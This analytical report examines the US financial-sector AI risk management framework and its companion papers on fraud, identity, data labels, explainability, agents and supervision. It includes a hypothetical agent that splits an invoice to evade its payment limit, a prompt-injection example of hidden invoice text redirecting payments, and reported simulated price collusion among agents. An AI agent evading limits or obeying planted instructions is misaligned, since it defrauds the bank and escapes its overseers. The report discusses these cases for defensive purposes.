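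Jeremy Grant, coordinator of the Better Identity Coalition, which co-chaired the work with ABA, told Help Net Security that four of the measures would help the most sectors: grants for states to modernise their identity systems, wider access to a Social Security database, faster NIST guidance on liveness detection, and a multi-agency task force to monitor AI-driven threats.

The database would be particularly useful against synthetic identities. With a customer's consent, a firm can ask the Social Security Administration whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number match, but only for some credit-related services. If the community bank could also run this check when opening ordinary accounts, it could catch a criminal who had attached an invented name to a child's number.

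Two members of Congress have introduced a bill to create state grants for digital identity documents such as mobile driving licences, which rely on the same type of cryptography as passkeys. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reports that Treasury has promised guidance on using digital credentials to identify new customers. NIST has drafted a guide for banks, but Biometric Update's *NIST publishes draft guidelines for financial firms implementing mDLs* cautions that the system of trust behind the licences still needs work.

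The authors chose actions that government could complete in two to three years, because earlier identity schemes had failed by being too complex. That timeline is still ambitious for a programme that needs action from Congress, several federal agencies and the states. Some of the coalition's members would also gain from the programme. CFOtech US's *Banks issue warning over AI-powered identity fraud risks* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and Okta as members, and all four offer passkey technology. Their interest doesn't weaken the cryptographic case for passkeys, which is strong.

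### AI-enhanced fraud

The fraud paper covers both attacks on the bank and scams in which customers send the money themselves. ABA also co-wrote this paper, which describes the main kinds of AI fraud and advises firms on education, incident response, reporting and technical controls.

Benda's July 2026 testimony explains ABA's thinking more fully. Benda argues that generative AI is "industrializing" traditional scams rather than replacing them, and cites a survey of 14 large banks in which bank-impersonation scams rose 150% from 2024 to 2025, to an average of 26,196 per bank. The survey supports the claim that impersonation is growing fast, but its figures cover all such scams, whether or not they used AI.

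Customer education has to change because the old warning signs are disappearing. Banks used to tell customers to look for bad grammar and strange images, but a language model writes fluently and a cloned voice can sound like a grandchild. Benda instead recommends that customers hang up and call the relative or the bank on a number they already have. Customers should also know that a bank will never ask them to move money to protect it.

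Employees need to recognise when a customer is being scammed. Typical signs are a sudden payment to a new recipient, great urgency, demands for secrecy, or someone coaching the customer over the phone. Asking what the payment is for may not be enough, because scammers teach their victims to lie to the bank.

Criminals also target employees directly. Suppose someone who looks and sounds like the community bank's chief executive makes a video call and asks an employee to wire $80,000 within the hour. Under a good response plan, the employee would end the call and ring the chief executive on the number in the staff directory. If the call was fake, the employee would keep any recording, warn colleagues and report the attempt. If the money had already gone, the bank would first ask the receiving bank to freeze it.

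The rule has to apply even when the chief executive really is calling, or employees will skip the check whenever the caller sounds impatient. A bank could rehearse this in ten minutes, which would probably do more good than another training video.

The paper can do little about small banks' lack of data. The U.S. Treasury reported in 2024 that one large firm had cut fraud by an estimated 50% with models trained only on its own records. Criminals stopped by such models are likely to move to smaller institutions, which have too few past cases to train comparable models. Treasury found no clearinghouse where firms of all sizes could share fraud data quickly.

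Qasim, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, notes that Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks share customer and transaction data without civil liability. The law is therefore not the main obstacle to sharing data. The ABA was still developing ways to share fraud indicators in July 2026.

Banks also depend on companies that have little reason to follow a banking paper. In the survey of large banks, social media companies took an average of almost two weeks to remove content that impersonated a bank, and did not respond to more than a fifth of requests.

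### The data nutrition label

A bank may never see the data that its AI models were trained on. If the data is old, incomplete or unsuited to the bank's customers, a model can fail in ways that are hard to predict from a sales presentation. A data nutrition label is a short, standard description of a dataset, modelled on the label on packaged food.

Researchers had developed the idea before Treasury took it up. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, emphasised context, because a dataset may suit one purpose and be harmful for another. In 2024, several financial firms asked Treasury for labels on vendors' AI systems. Duo Security's *The Unique AI Cybersecurity Challenges in the Financial Sector* reports that they wanted to know what data a model was trained on and where that data came from.

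PNC, whose executives helped lead the partnership, wrote the 2026 resource with an FSSCC working group. The resource recommends a structured way to evaluate data quality, and a companion video demonstrates the label in practice. PNC's involvement helps because a bank that buys and builds AI knows what to ask. But PNC is one of the largest US banks, and a form its data staff can complete easily may be difficult for a bank with a dozen employees.

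A label for the community bank's fraud model might look like this. The dataset is invented, and the fields are illustrative rather than the FSSCC's template.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contents | 40 million card payments, including 48,000 marked as fraud (0.12%) |
| Source | Two US payment processors, whose contracts allow its use for training |
| Period | January 2023 to December 2024 |
| How fraud was identified | Disputes that the card issuer decided in the customer's favour |
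| Personal data | Card numbers removed; ZIP codes and merchants' names kept |
| Known gaps | Only 4% of payments come from rural areas |
| Suitable use | Scoring card payments for staff to review |
| Unsuitable uses | Wire transfers; decisions on credit |
| Last review | March 2026 |

The rural gap is the most obvious concern. If rural payments had the average fraud rate, the training data would include only about 1,900 cases of rural fraud. The bank could therefore run last year's rural payments through the model and count the false alarms.

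An employee who read only the fraud rate would miss a problem with how the processors identified fraud. If a scammer persuaded customers to pay, the card issuer may have rejected their disputes because they had authorised the payments. The dataset would then record those scams as normal payments, and a model trained on it would learn to let similar ones through.

The bank can also use the label when it reviews vendors. ZwillGen notes that vendor due diligence in the FS AI RMF includes data provenance and secondary use. The bank could ask for a completed label before signing a contract, and the contract could require a new one whenever the vendor retrains the model.

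In most cases, though, the vendor would have to fill in the label, and a small customer can't easily make it do so. The Washington Times (2024) compared the proposed labels to the Food and Drug Administration's food labels. Those are mandatory and a laboratory can check them, but the community bank can't inspect the vendor's 40 million payments to verify a label.

The label works less well for the website chatbot, whose vendor may have nothing to put in the "source" field. The bank would learn more by labelling the documents it controls, such as the fee schedule the chatbot takes its answers from.

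### Explaining a generative model

Banks are used to models that let them see how much each factor contributed to a result. For example, a lender can see from a credit scorecard that an applicant scored 618 instead of the required 660 because they lost 30 points for high card balances and 12 for a short credit history.

A large language model calculates its answer from billions of numbers, and no single number represents card balances. It may also give different answers to the same question. If a user asks it to explain an answer, it generates more text, which may sound convincing without matching the calculation that produced the answer.

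Existing supervisory guidance doesn't fit such models well. *Managing explanations*, from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that many guidelines never mention explainability, though their provisions on documentation, validation and monitoring depend on it. Banks would struggle to meet these provisions with complex models, especially models bought from someone else.

*AI and Explainability in Finance*, the FSSCC's paper with the trade association Bank Policy Institute, separates two ideas that bankers often combine. As Wolf & Company's *AI Explainability* summarises it, interpretability is a technical understanding of how a model works, while explainability is a justification of its output that makes sense to the business. A bank may achieve explainability without interpretability. For example, it can show that its chatbot quoted a $35 overdraft fee because the software retrieved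 that line from the current fee schedule.

The paper recommends work in five areas, which the community bank could apply to its chatbot as follows:

- **Governance:** one employee answers for the chatbot, under policies that follow the NIST AI RMF.
- **Data:** a nutrition label describes the documents it uses.
- **Prompts:** fixed instructions and automatic filters keep it to questions about fees and balances.
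- **Testing:** staff try unusual questions and check whether some groups of customers get worse answers.
- **Monitoring:** the bank tracks changes in behaviour. If the chatbot normally refers 8% of questions to staff and the figure falls to 2% after an update, something has changed, even if nobody knows why.

Most of these measures make the chatbot more dependable without explaining how it reaches an answer. They suit questions about fees, because the bank can check the answers against a published schedule, but they help less when there is no correct answer to look up.

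The distinction also creates a risk that an employee will write a sensible business justification for an output without knowing whether the model relied on the factors it cites. Wolf & Company, which sells AI advice, welcomes separate explanations for regulators, staff and customers. These can reasonably differ in detail, but the bank should base them all on the same record of what the system did.

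In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) draw on interviews with twenty people who work in finance to argue that explainability trades off against regulation, budgets and response times as well as accuracy. A card-fraud model has a fraction of a second to score a payment, so the bank may have to do without a slow explanation method, or run it only on the payments that staff review.

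### Can testing replace an explanation?

CRI took a similar position in its response to the FSB's June 2026 draft practices, the eighth of which concerned explainability and transparency. Because firms cannot always explain an advanced model's output, CRI urged the FSB to move away from "total engineering transparency" and make governance, testing, monitoring and documentation the main ways of meeting the transparency goal. Under CRI's proposal, supervisors would weigh a model's explainability against its predictive power and track record.

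This is a reasonable standard for many tools. The community bank doesn't need to know why its drafting assistant used one adjective rather than another, and it learns more about the chatbot from 50 test questions than it would from a diagram of the language model. People also rely on some medicines because trials have shown that they work, though scientists only partly understand how.

Credit is different because US law gives applicants a right to know why they were denied. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that denies credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, so "You did not reach our minimum score" is not enough. The regulation contains no exception for complicated models.

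Testing alone cannot satisfy this duty, because it produces evidence about a system's decisions as a group. Suppose a lender tests a language model on 10,000 old applications and finds that it predicts defaults better than the scorecard. The result may justify using the model, but the lender can't use it to tell a rejected applicant which factors counted against her.

Asking the model for its reason doesn't solve the problem either. If it answers "insufficient income", the lender can raise the income in the applicant's file and run the model again. If the model still rejects the application, income was probably not the deciding factor, and a letter that gave it as the reason could be false. Repeating this test for every factor gives a better estimate, but factors interact, and the model may give different results for the same file.

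However, the law requires a lender only to name the main factors in its decision, not to explain how the software weighed them. A lender could therefore have a language model read income from payslips, have an employee check the figures, and use a scorecard to make the decision. It could then give accurate reasons even though the language model is opaque.

CRI did not ask for an exemption from such laws, and in the same response it welcomed the FSB's reminder that firms must still meet local legal requirements. The disagreement is narrower than it first seems, but CRI's wording could mislead a lender that took "transparency objectives" to include letters to rejected applicants. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported the FSB's final version in October. US lenders must follow Regulation B, but the FSB's decisions are not binding.

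In 2024, Treasury urged caution about using generative AI where a firm must explain the output, and that remains the safer guide for credit. A lender that cannot identify the principal reasons for a model's denial should not let the model make that decision, however well it performs in tests.

### How the papers support the FS AI RMF

Grant Thornton describes the FS AI RMF as the central resource of the six, with the others adding detail on particular risks. Treasury and its industry partners published a short guide to using the six together, the *Financial Sector AI Deliverable Reference and Application Guide*. The table matches each resource to the parts of the Risk and Control Matrix closest to it in subject.

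| Resource | Closest parts of the matrix | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authentication | Measure 2.7, on security and resilience | Specific attacks to test against, and defences in order of maturity |
| AI-enhanced fraud | Govern 2.2, on training; MG-4.1.6, on incident response | Content for staff training, and steps for dealing with a deepfake |
| Data nutrition label | Objectives on data quality and provenance; GV-6.1.1, on choosing vendors | A standard record to request and keep |
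| Explainability | Measure 2.9, on explaining models; MS-2.4.1, on monitoring | Methods for systems that a firm cannot fully interpret |

The match is weakest for identity and fraud, because CRI wrote most of the matrix for risks from a firm's own AI. The adoption stage is therefore a poor guide to which papers a bank needs. A bank in the Initial stage could leave the explainability paper for later, but it should still read the other two now, since a criminal can use a cloned voice to call any bank, whatever its adoption stage.

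## How well the framework covers AI agents and risks shared across firms

The FS AI RMF was finished shortly before AI changed in ways that matter to banks. FTI Consulting dates the text to 9 February 2026. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the largest US banks to discuss Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that finds security flaws in software. In June the FSB published the draft practices that CRI responded to. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB wanted firms to put stronger controls on systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. In its response, CRI, which co-wrote the framework, described risks that a single firm's controls may miss.

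### Generative and agentic AI in the framework

CRI had generative AI in mind from the start, and drew on NIST's 2024 supplement on the subject.

The framework covers agents less directly. None of the ten objectives that Taft summarised in Illinois Lawyer Now mentions a particular kind of AI. But some parts of the framework suit agents well, such as the objective on supervising AI (GV-3.2.1) and the mechanisms for shutting systems down.

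Suppose the community bank adds an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The bank's policy under GV-3.2.1 could require the agent to have its own account, so that staff can restrict it to the payment system and withdraw its access within a minute. If the agent logs in with an employee's password, the records will show that the employee made the payments.

The agent would probably put the bank at the Embedded stage, as KPMG describes the stages. Some of the 37 objectives that apply only at that stage are presumably meant for systems like this agent.

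### What specialists asked for in February

After Treasury announced the project, American Banker reported what outside specialists wanted from it. Chris Radkowski of Pathlock, an identity security company, asked for AI inventories, human checkpoints for autonomous systems and protection against corrupted data. Ram Varadarajan of the security firm Acalvio wanted defences against data poisoning and prompt injection, and "automated circuit breakers" to disconnect agents that misbehave. American Banker concluded that the framework met these requests, though it meets some more fully than others.

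| Request | What the framework has | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | Six objectives under GV-1.6 | Closely |
| Human checkpoints | Defined oversight roles, and supervision policies under GV-3.2.1 | Closely, though each firm decides where to put the checkpoints |
| Protection against manipulated data and prompts | Standards for data quality and provenance | Partly. They help against poisoned training data but much less against hidden prompts |
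| Automatic cut-offs | Mechanisms for shutting systems down | Partly. A firm could rely on a person to act |

In data poisoning, an attacker plants false examples in the data a model learns from. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it is working. A fraudster might send a bank an invoice with a line of white text that tells its AI agent to pay a different account. Knowing where the model's training data came from doesn't help, because the instruction arrives after training. The bank needs a control that works even if the agent follows the hidden instruction, such as letting it pay only accounts that an employee has already approved.

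An automatic shutdown mechanism differs from one that an employee must trigger mostly in how fast it acts. If a faulty agent sends a $500 payment every second, it pays out $300,000 in the ten minutes an employee might take to notice and react. A rule that suspends the agent after 20 payments in a minute would limit the loss to $10,000. Better Markets, a US non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the FSB that speed is the distinctive risk of agents, because harm can spread faster than people can intervene.

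### Software flaws and slow committees

The Cyber Risk Institute warned the FSB that AI finds vulnerabilities so quickly that manual repairs "can no longer keep pace". Risk managers now have to make decisions faster than their committees were designed to support.

Suppose a bank's technology committee meets every 30 days and must approve any urgent change to a system. If a flaw becomes public on a random day, the fix waits an average of 15 days for approval. If attackers need three weeks to build a working attack, the bank is exposed for little more than a day on average. If AI cuts their preparation to two days, the average exposure rises to 13 days.

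Federal Reserve officials described AI as both a threat and a defence. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, noted that firms could use Mythos to find and repair their own flaws, while criminals could use it to exploit them. She added that banks of all sizes were concerned about access to the model. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Cook (2026), a Fed governor, said that AI helps programmers write so much code that security reviewers may struggle to check it. She also thought AI might leave banks more resilient to attack. That seems most likely for banks that can install repairs quickly.

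A bank could easily respond to the FS AI RMF's 81 Govern objectives by creating more committees, though the framework doesn't require a committee to approve every decision. A better arrangement would be to authorize a named employee in advance to install a critical repair or take a system offline immediately, and have a committee review the decision afterward, perhaps within a week. This rule would fit well in the incident response plan under MG-4.1.6.

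The community bank has less control because it can't repair the vendor's chatbot. It can set a deadline for urgent repairs in the service level agreement under GV-6.2.3 and disconnect the chatbot until the vendor fixes it.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

CRI also asked who is responsible when a firm treats agents as "synthetic employees" and one acts outside its intended scope.

In one example, a bank lets an AI agent make invoice payments of up to $5,000 without approval. The agent receives a $12,000 invoice and splits it into three payments of $4,000. The vendor points out that the agent respected the limit. The employee who set the limit did not anticipate that the agent would divide an invoice, and the finance manager did not notice the split because no single payment needed a review.

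The bank's responsibility to outsiders is fairly clear. As Better Markets notes, the FSB's draft held firms accountable for AI they did not build. Responsibility inside the bank is harder to assign, because the employee and the finance manager can each reasonably argue that the mistake was someone else's. Calling the agent an employee makes this worse, because a bank can ask an employee for reasons and dismiss one who evades a spending limit, but it can only change an agent's permissions or stop using it.

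Better Markets proposed that every high-risk use have a named senior owner, who could not pass the responsibility to a vendor and would keep it even if nobody could explain the system's decision. The Risk and Control Matrix lets each firm choose the owners, so a bank can adopt this proposal and still follow the framework.

Better Markets also wanted firms to reassess a system whenever it behaves outside its documented scope. That requirement would be easy to add to the supervision policy under GV-3.2.1. In the example, the first split invoice would trigger a review, provided that a person or a tool was checking for split invoices. For agents that handle customers' money, Better Markets went further and asked for a strong presumption against full autonomy, so a bank would have to justify leaving a person out.

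### Interactions that no single firm sees

A bank could supervise its own agents well and still be at risk from how they interact with agents outside the bank. CRI told the FSB that oversight within one institution may not fully capture this risk.

Suppose an investment firm's agent sells a bond whenever its price falls 2% in an hour. The sales push the price down further. A bank has lent money against the same bond, and its agent responds by demanding more collateral from borrowers. The borrowers' agents sell the bond to raise cash, the price falls again, and the investment firm's agent sells more. Every agent has followed its instructions and every firm's log looks normal, so someone would have to compare the logs to see the loop.

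It is hard to say how likely this is with current AI. Better Markets cites a crypto crash in October 2025, when automated selling led to about $19.3 billion in forced liquidations and wiped out some 1.6 million accounts within an hour. The crash is good evidence of how fast automated selling can spread, but Better Markets attributes it to algorithms in general and doesn't show that AI agents played a part. Cook explained that traditional trading algorithms follow rigid rules, while newer ones learn from experience and adapt to the market.

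Experiments with AI agents have had mixed results. Better Markets cites Oxford researchers who observed agents in financial simulations colluding on prices without being programmed to. Cook also listed collusion among models and more correlated trading as risks, but cited a reassuring study by two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee. In their laboratory-style study of investment decisions, agents built on language models relied more on data than humans did and were less likely to follow the crowd.

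That result is about whether agents copy one another, but they can also act alike for other reasons. If a thousand agents run on the same model and read the same news, they may all sell at the same moment without watching one another.

### A hundred banks and one model

The same problem arises with ordinary tools that never trade. Suppose 100 banks each use a model to screen card payments for fraud. Each bank has tested its model, found that it fails on 1% of days, and accepted this because it has a fallback. The banks could be using 100 separate models that fail independently, or they could all depend on the same one.

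| | 100 separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank's model fails on a given day | 1% | 1% |
| Failures per year, added up across all banks | 365 | 365 |
| Days when ten or more banks fail together | About one in 36,000 years | Three or four every year |
| Banks affected on those days | Almost always ten or eleven | All 100 |

The first two rows, which contain everything a bank can learn from its own tests, are identical in both versions. In either version, each bank could meet every control objective and have excellent evidence. Only someone who knows which model the other 99 banks use could tell the versions apart.

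The fallbacks would also help less than each bank expects. If one bank blocks all payments above $500 for a day, its customers can use another card. If 100 banks do so on the same day, many customers have no other card that works, and the vendor's support desk gets 100 urgent calls.

Real banks fall between the two versions. They buy from different vendors, but several of those vendors may rely on the same language model or cloud provider. A bank can use its AI inventory under GV-1.6 to find out whether two of its own tools share a model, but not how many other banks use that model.

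Outages are also easier to deal with than other shared failures because everyone notices them. If a shared model misses a new type of fraud, all 100 banks could lose money for weeks, and each might assume it had just been unlucky.

### Better Markets' criticism and CRI's partial agreement

In criticising the FSB's draft, Better Markets asked the FSB to state that practices at individual firms are "necessary but not sufficient". The point applies equally to the FS AI RMF, which is also written for individual firms.

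Better Markets bases its argument mainly on incentives. A bank that picks the most popular fraud model pays for its own losses when the model fails, but not for the wider disruption when the model fails at many banks at once. It therefore has little reason to choose a less common model that costs slightly more. Better Markets wanted supervisors to monitor how many firms depend on the same models, data and providers, and to run exercises in which the whole sector rehearses a failure.

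CRI accepted much of the diagnosis. It called concentration "a shared stability concern" that needs coordinated oversight, and wrote that firm-level practices "may not fully address" systemic risks. Better Markets wanted national authorities to turn the voluntary practices into "supervisory expectations with teeth". CRI, whose members include the firms that would have to meet those expectations, asked the FSB only to consider whether more analysis of the whole system would be useful.

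By August, the FSB's chair, Bailey (2026), had warned governments in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* about the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models) and said that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly fall.

Some of the necessary data may be easy to collect. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also responded to the FSB, suggested measures that would connect firms' inventories to scenario analysis for the sector. CRI's proposed AI bill of materials would suit this purpose, although CRI proposed it for each firm's own use. If all 100 banks reported which model their fraud software runs on, a regulator could quickly see that they depend on the same one. The FBIIC, with its 18 regulators, would be a sensible body to combine the reports.

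Such reporting need not conflict with lighter supervision of small banks, since naming a model takes each bank a few minutes if the vendor will disclose it. InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (2026) reports that Bowman called for lighter supervision in July, arguing that rules for large, complex uses of AI should not apply uniformly. But a supervisor who looked only at large banks could miss a vendor that serves a thousand community banks.

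### Can objectives that name no technology keep up?

CRI has a good general answer to the charge that the framework is already out of date. It advised the FSB to describe the behavior, limits and risks of AI systems instead of naming technologies, such as large language models, that may be replaced. Better Markets agreed that this approach was right for a fast-moving field, but it worried that firms would treat flexibility as a reason to do nothing. It proposed a review at least every 18 to 24 months.

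GV-6.1.1, the objective on choosing AI vendors, covers agents as well as other AI because its criteria of security, privacy, due diligence and contracts don't depend on the type of AI. For a fraud model, a bank might ask about accuracy and the source of the training data. For an agent that pays invoices, it would ask which systems the agent can enter, whether the bank can cap the agent's payments, and how the vendor tests for prompt injection.

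But the bank has to think of the new questions itself. A bank that wrote its vendor questionnaire for fraud models in February could send the same form to the agent's vendor in November and believe it had met GV-6.1.1. Federal regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk, so a bank can't copy the missing questions from there.

NIST appears to think general wording needs a supplement. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) lists proposed sets of security controls for predictive, generative and agentic AI, each in a separate document. CRI could likewise add sample controls for agents to the Control Objective Reference Guide, and update them as the products change, without changing its 230 objectives.

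Concentration is harder to address through GV-6.1.1, and new sample controls would not be enough. Suppose one vendor has the best security, the clearest contract and the most thorough audit report, and a hundred banks that apply the objective carefully all choose it. Each bank has made a sound decision by its own criteria, but together they have created the shared dependence that CRI warned the FSB about.

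## What weight the documents carry with supervisors and in law

A bank can ignore GV-6.1.1 and the other 229 objectives without breaking the law. Treasury released the two documents and industry bodies published them, but no agency has adopted either one as a regulation. The AI Lexicon also has a disclaimer that, according to ZwillGen, the definitions do not control supervisory statements or international agreements and should not be applied as Treasury's official views.

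Treasury still hoped to influence supervision. Its February announcement described a shared vocabulary as "supporting more consistent supervision and implementation." This is consistent with the disclaimer only if examiners use the Lexicon to understand what a bank tells them and use the law to decide whether the bank has done anything wrong.

### How a voluntary document can affect a bank

The documents are most likely to carry weight through bank examinations. A US bank has a general duty to operate safely and soundly, but no statute explains what this means for a chatbot. An examiner judging one needs some picture of good practice, and a list that more than 100 financial firms helped to write is an obvious source. But under rules that the federal banking agencies adopted in 2021, examiners may not criticise a bank for failing to comply with guidance, even the agencies' own. An examiner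 therefore couldn't simply cite the list and would have to cite the problem itself, such as a chatbot that showed customers the wrong balances for two days because nobody at the bank could switch it off.

Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports for Reuters that banks typically comply closely with guidance like the OCC's, although it does not bind them as a rule would. They have good reason to comply, since the agency that writes the guidance also examines them and decides on their merger applications. No such agency backs the FS AI RMF, so a bank risks less by not following it.

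A bank can also unintentionally bind itself to the FS AI RMF. If its board adopts a policy of following the framework, auditors will test the bank against it. Suppose the community bank's board adopts such a policy, and staff complete 60 of the 193 objectives before they run out of time. The auditor then reports 133 departures from the bank's own policy, and an examiner can fairly ask why management did not follow it. If the bank had also advertised that it follows the framework, a regulator could treat the claim as deceptive. A bank that wants to use only part of the framework should state this in the policy.

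Vendor contracts can create legal obligations more directly. A large bank could require its chatbot vendor to supply monthly the monitoring data the bank needs for MS-2.4.1. The vendor would then have to provide the data under ordinary contract law, whatever the status of the framework.

Lawsuits are the least predictable route. Suppose a customer whose balance the chatbot revealed sues the community bank for negligence. The customer's lawyer could show the jury MS-2.10.1, on examining privacy risks, and ask why the bank skipped a step that the industry's own framework recommends. The bank would answer that the framework is voluntary. ZwillGen advises companies to resist any argument that a Lexicon definition sets a binding standard of care (the level of caution the law requires), but to expect opponents to cite the Lexicon as support for what counts as reasonable governance.

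US courts generally treat industry standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a defendant who followed them can still be held liable. In a well-known 1932 case, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, although most tug owners did not supply them. A bank that met all 193 objectives could likewise be held liable if it missed an obvious precaution that CRI left out.

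### Predictions and documented cases

Much of this is prediction. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, state regulators look to such guidance to learn about emerging best practice, and the evidence behind many of the controls should withstand an audit or an examination. The firm wrote this five days after the release, before any examiner could have tested it.

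No published enforcement order or court decision appears to have relied on either document. Courts have had little time to do so, since a lawsuit about a chatbot launched in spring 2026 would rarely have reached a judgment by December. Examiners could have used the matrix without the public finding out, because federal rules keep examination reports confidential.

The evidence is better for SR 11-7, the 2011 federal guidance on model risk management. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and allows Congress to overturn them. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* takes the GAO's conclusion to mean that SR 11-7 carried "full supervisory expectation regardless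 of its label".

The article reads a little too much into the GAO's conclusion. The act defines "rule" broadly enough to cover many general policy statements, and the conclusion did not make SR 11-7 enforceable against banks. But bankers treated SR 11-7 almost as a requirement for fifteen years, which supports the article's wider point about labels. The FS AI RMF cannot become a rule in the same way, because the act covers only federal agencies and CRI is a private body.

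### The April guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, two months after the FS AI RMF came out, the agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2 and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. Neither document covers generative or agentic AI.

The federal guidance covers the community bank's fraud model, which the bank mostly knows how to manage, if it meets the narrower definition of a model. The guidance does not cover the chatbot or the drafting assistant, although the chatbot is the tool most likely to embarrass the bank in front of its customers. The FS AI RMF covers all three. It is likely to matter most for the tools that the federal agencies left out, because a bank has less official guidance to use instead.

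American Banker's writer thinks examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors these tools and what its "effective challenge" is, meaning critical review by people competent and independent enough to question a system. In the writer's view, SR 26-2 lets banks choose how to answer such questions, but they must still answer them.

The writer also complains that SR 26-2 does not specify what replaces the old expectation for generative and agentic AI. The agencies evidently did not refer banks to the FS AI RMF, even though they belong to the group of regulators that helped develop it. They may have thought a reference would look like an endorsement, or that it was too soon to cite a framework only two months old.

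Examiners do seem to be asking about AI. According to CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, AI questions have been a normal part of routine federal examinations since April. The questions cover whether a system can reach data it should not, whether the bank can shut it down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards. CIMCON sells model management software, so it benefits when bankers worry about these questions. But Schroeder also reports that US regulators have been asking banks how they use advanced models, what limits they set and how they monitor them.

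A bank that had worked through the matrix could address nearly all of this, but it is unclear whether the examiner would give it any credit for having used the FS AI RMF.

### The state examiners' playbook

Next, on 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state banking agencies, released the playbook of questions, document requests and risk tiers. It is for examinations of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to the CSBS announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Nonbank firms include many mortgage lenders and money transmitters, which have no federal bank examiner.

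The state playbook also covers generative AI, as PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) points out. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and the state and federal examiners often share the work. If the community bank has a state charter, a state examiner could therefore arrive with prepared questions about the chatbot, while the federal examiner's guidance excludes it.

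This would be a good test of Lowenstein Sandler's prediction about state regulators. The CSBS belongs to the FBIIC, so it was close to the development of the FS AI RMF, but it is unclear whether the playbook cites the framework. If it does, a state examiner might accept the bank's completed matrix as a first response to a document request. If it does not, the bank can still reuse the underlying records, because an examiner who asks for an AI inventory is unlikely to care which framework prompted it, but the bank would have to match the records to the questions itself.

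### The OCC's sixteen components

The OCC followed on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54 and its framework for examiners, under the heading "Super Intelligence". For national banks, the framework closed part of the gap left by the April guidance.

The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups them under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars. The right-hand column below shows the closest material in the FS AI RMF or in the NIST sub-categories it uses. The matches are by topic, and the OCC did not make them.

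| Pillar | Components | Closest parts of the FS AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Map 1.1, on what a system is for |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | Map 5.1, on the likelihood and size of impacts |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | GV-3.2.1, on supervising AI; Measure 2.10, on privacy; GV-1.1.1, on laws; Measure 2.7, on security |
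| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting | Govern 2, on responsibilities; MS-2.4.1, on monitoring |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | The shutdown objective; MG-4.1.6, on incident response |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation; vendors; internal audit | Most of Measure; GV-6, on vendors; the examples of evidence in the Reference Guide |

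Both groups set out to cover the same risks, and the overlap is large. But the OCC's executive summary refers only to the executive order, the statute that defines AI and the OCC's own April bulletin, not to the FS AI RMF, so a national bank's examiner may not have read the matrix.

The differences are mostly about agents. The OCC suggests that a bank document who or what may start a system, which data it may reach, which actions it may take and when a person should suspend it. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the cybersecurity component, a bank may count the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of its attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to exploit. An agent that can only read invoices gives a fraudster less to exploit than one that can also change suppliers' bank details.

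The OCC also considered agents that belong to others. Suppose a customer gives a personal AI assistant the password to the bank's website, and the assistant checks the balance through the bank's chatbot forty times a day. The bank didn't buy this agent and can't list it as one of its own systems, but it still has to decide whether to give it access. The bank would have to interpret CRI's objectives broadly to cover this case.

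The OCC asks for less on one point, as it does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI. A risk appetite is a statement of how much risk the board will accept. Banks can manage AI risk under the limits they already have for credit, compliance and operational risk. Morrison Foerster notes that a board may still set a separate AI risk appetite. A bank that follows the FS AI RMF might choose to do so.

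The OCC avoids requirements throughout, writing of what a bank "may" do and what "could" be relevant, and Morrison Foerster concludes that the framework sets no enforceable standards. But Schroeder remarks that banks comply closely with such guidance, so a national bank's compliance officer will probably treat the sixteen components as a list of likely questions and prepare an answer to each.

Work on the FS AI RMF would help with this, but the officer would have to rearrange it. The matrix is organized by objective, while an examiner who follows the OCC is likely to pick one use of AI and ask about matters such as its purpose and risks. For the chatbot, the bank could filter its matrix for rows with evidence about that tool, copy the records into one file and add a rating of the consequences if the chatbot failed. The bank would also have to keep the file current, because the OCC intends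 to update its framework regularly.

The OCC says in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text, which fits the lexicon's definition of a human in the loop.

### Should regulators say more?

The April exclusion started an argument among people who follow bank supervision. In June, Stanley (2026) reported in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators said they held back because generative and agentic AI develop too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical. Stanley argues that banks must face up to the risks anyway.

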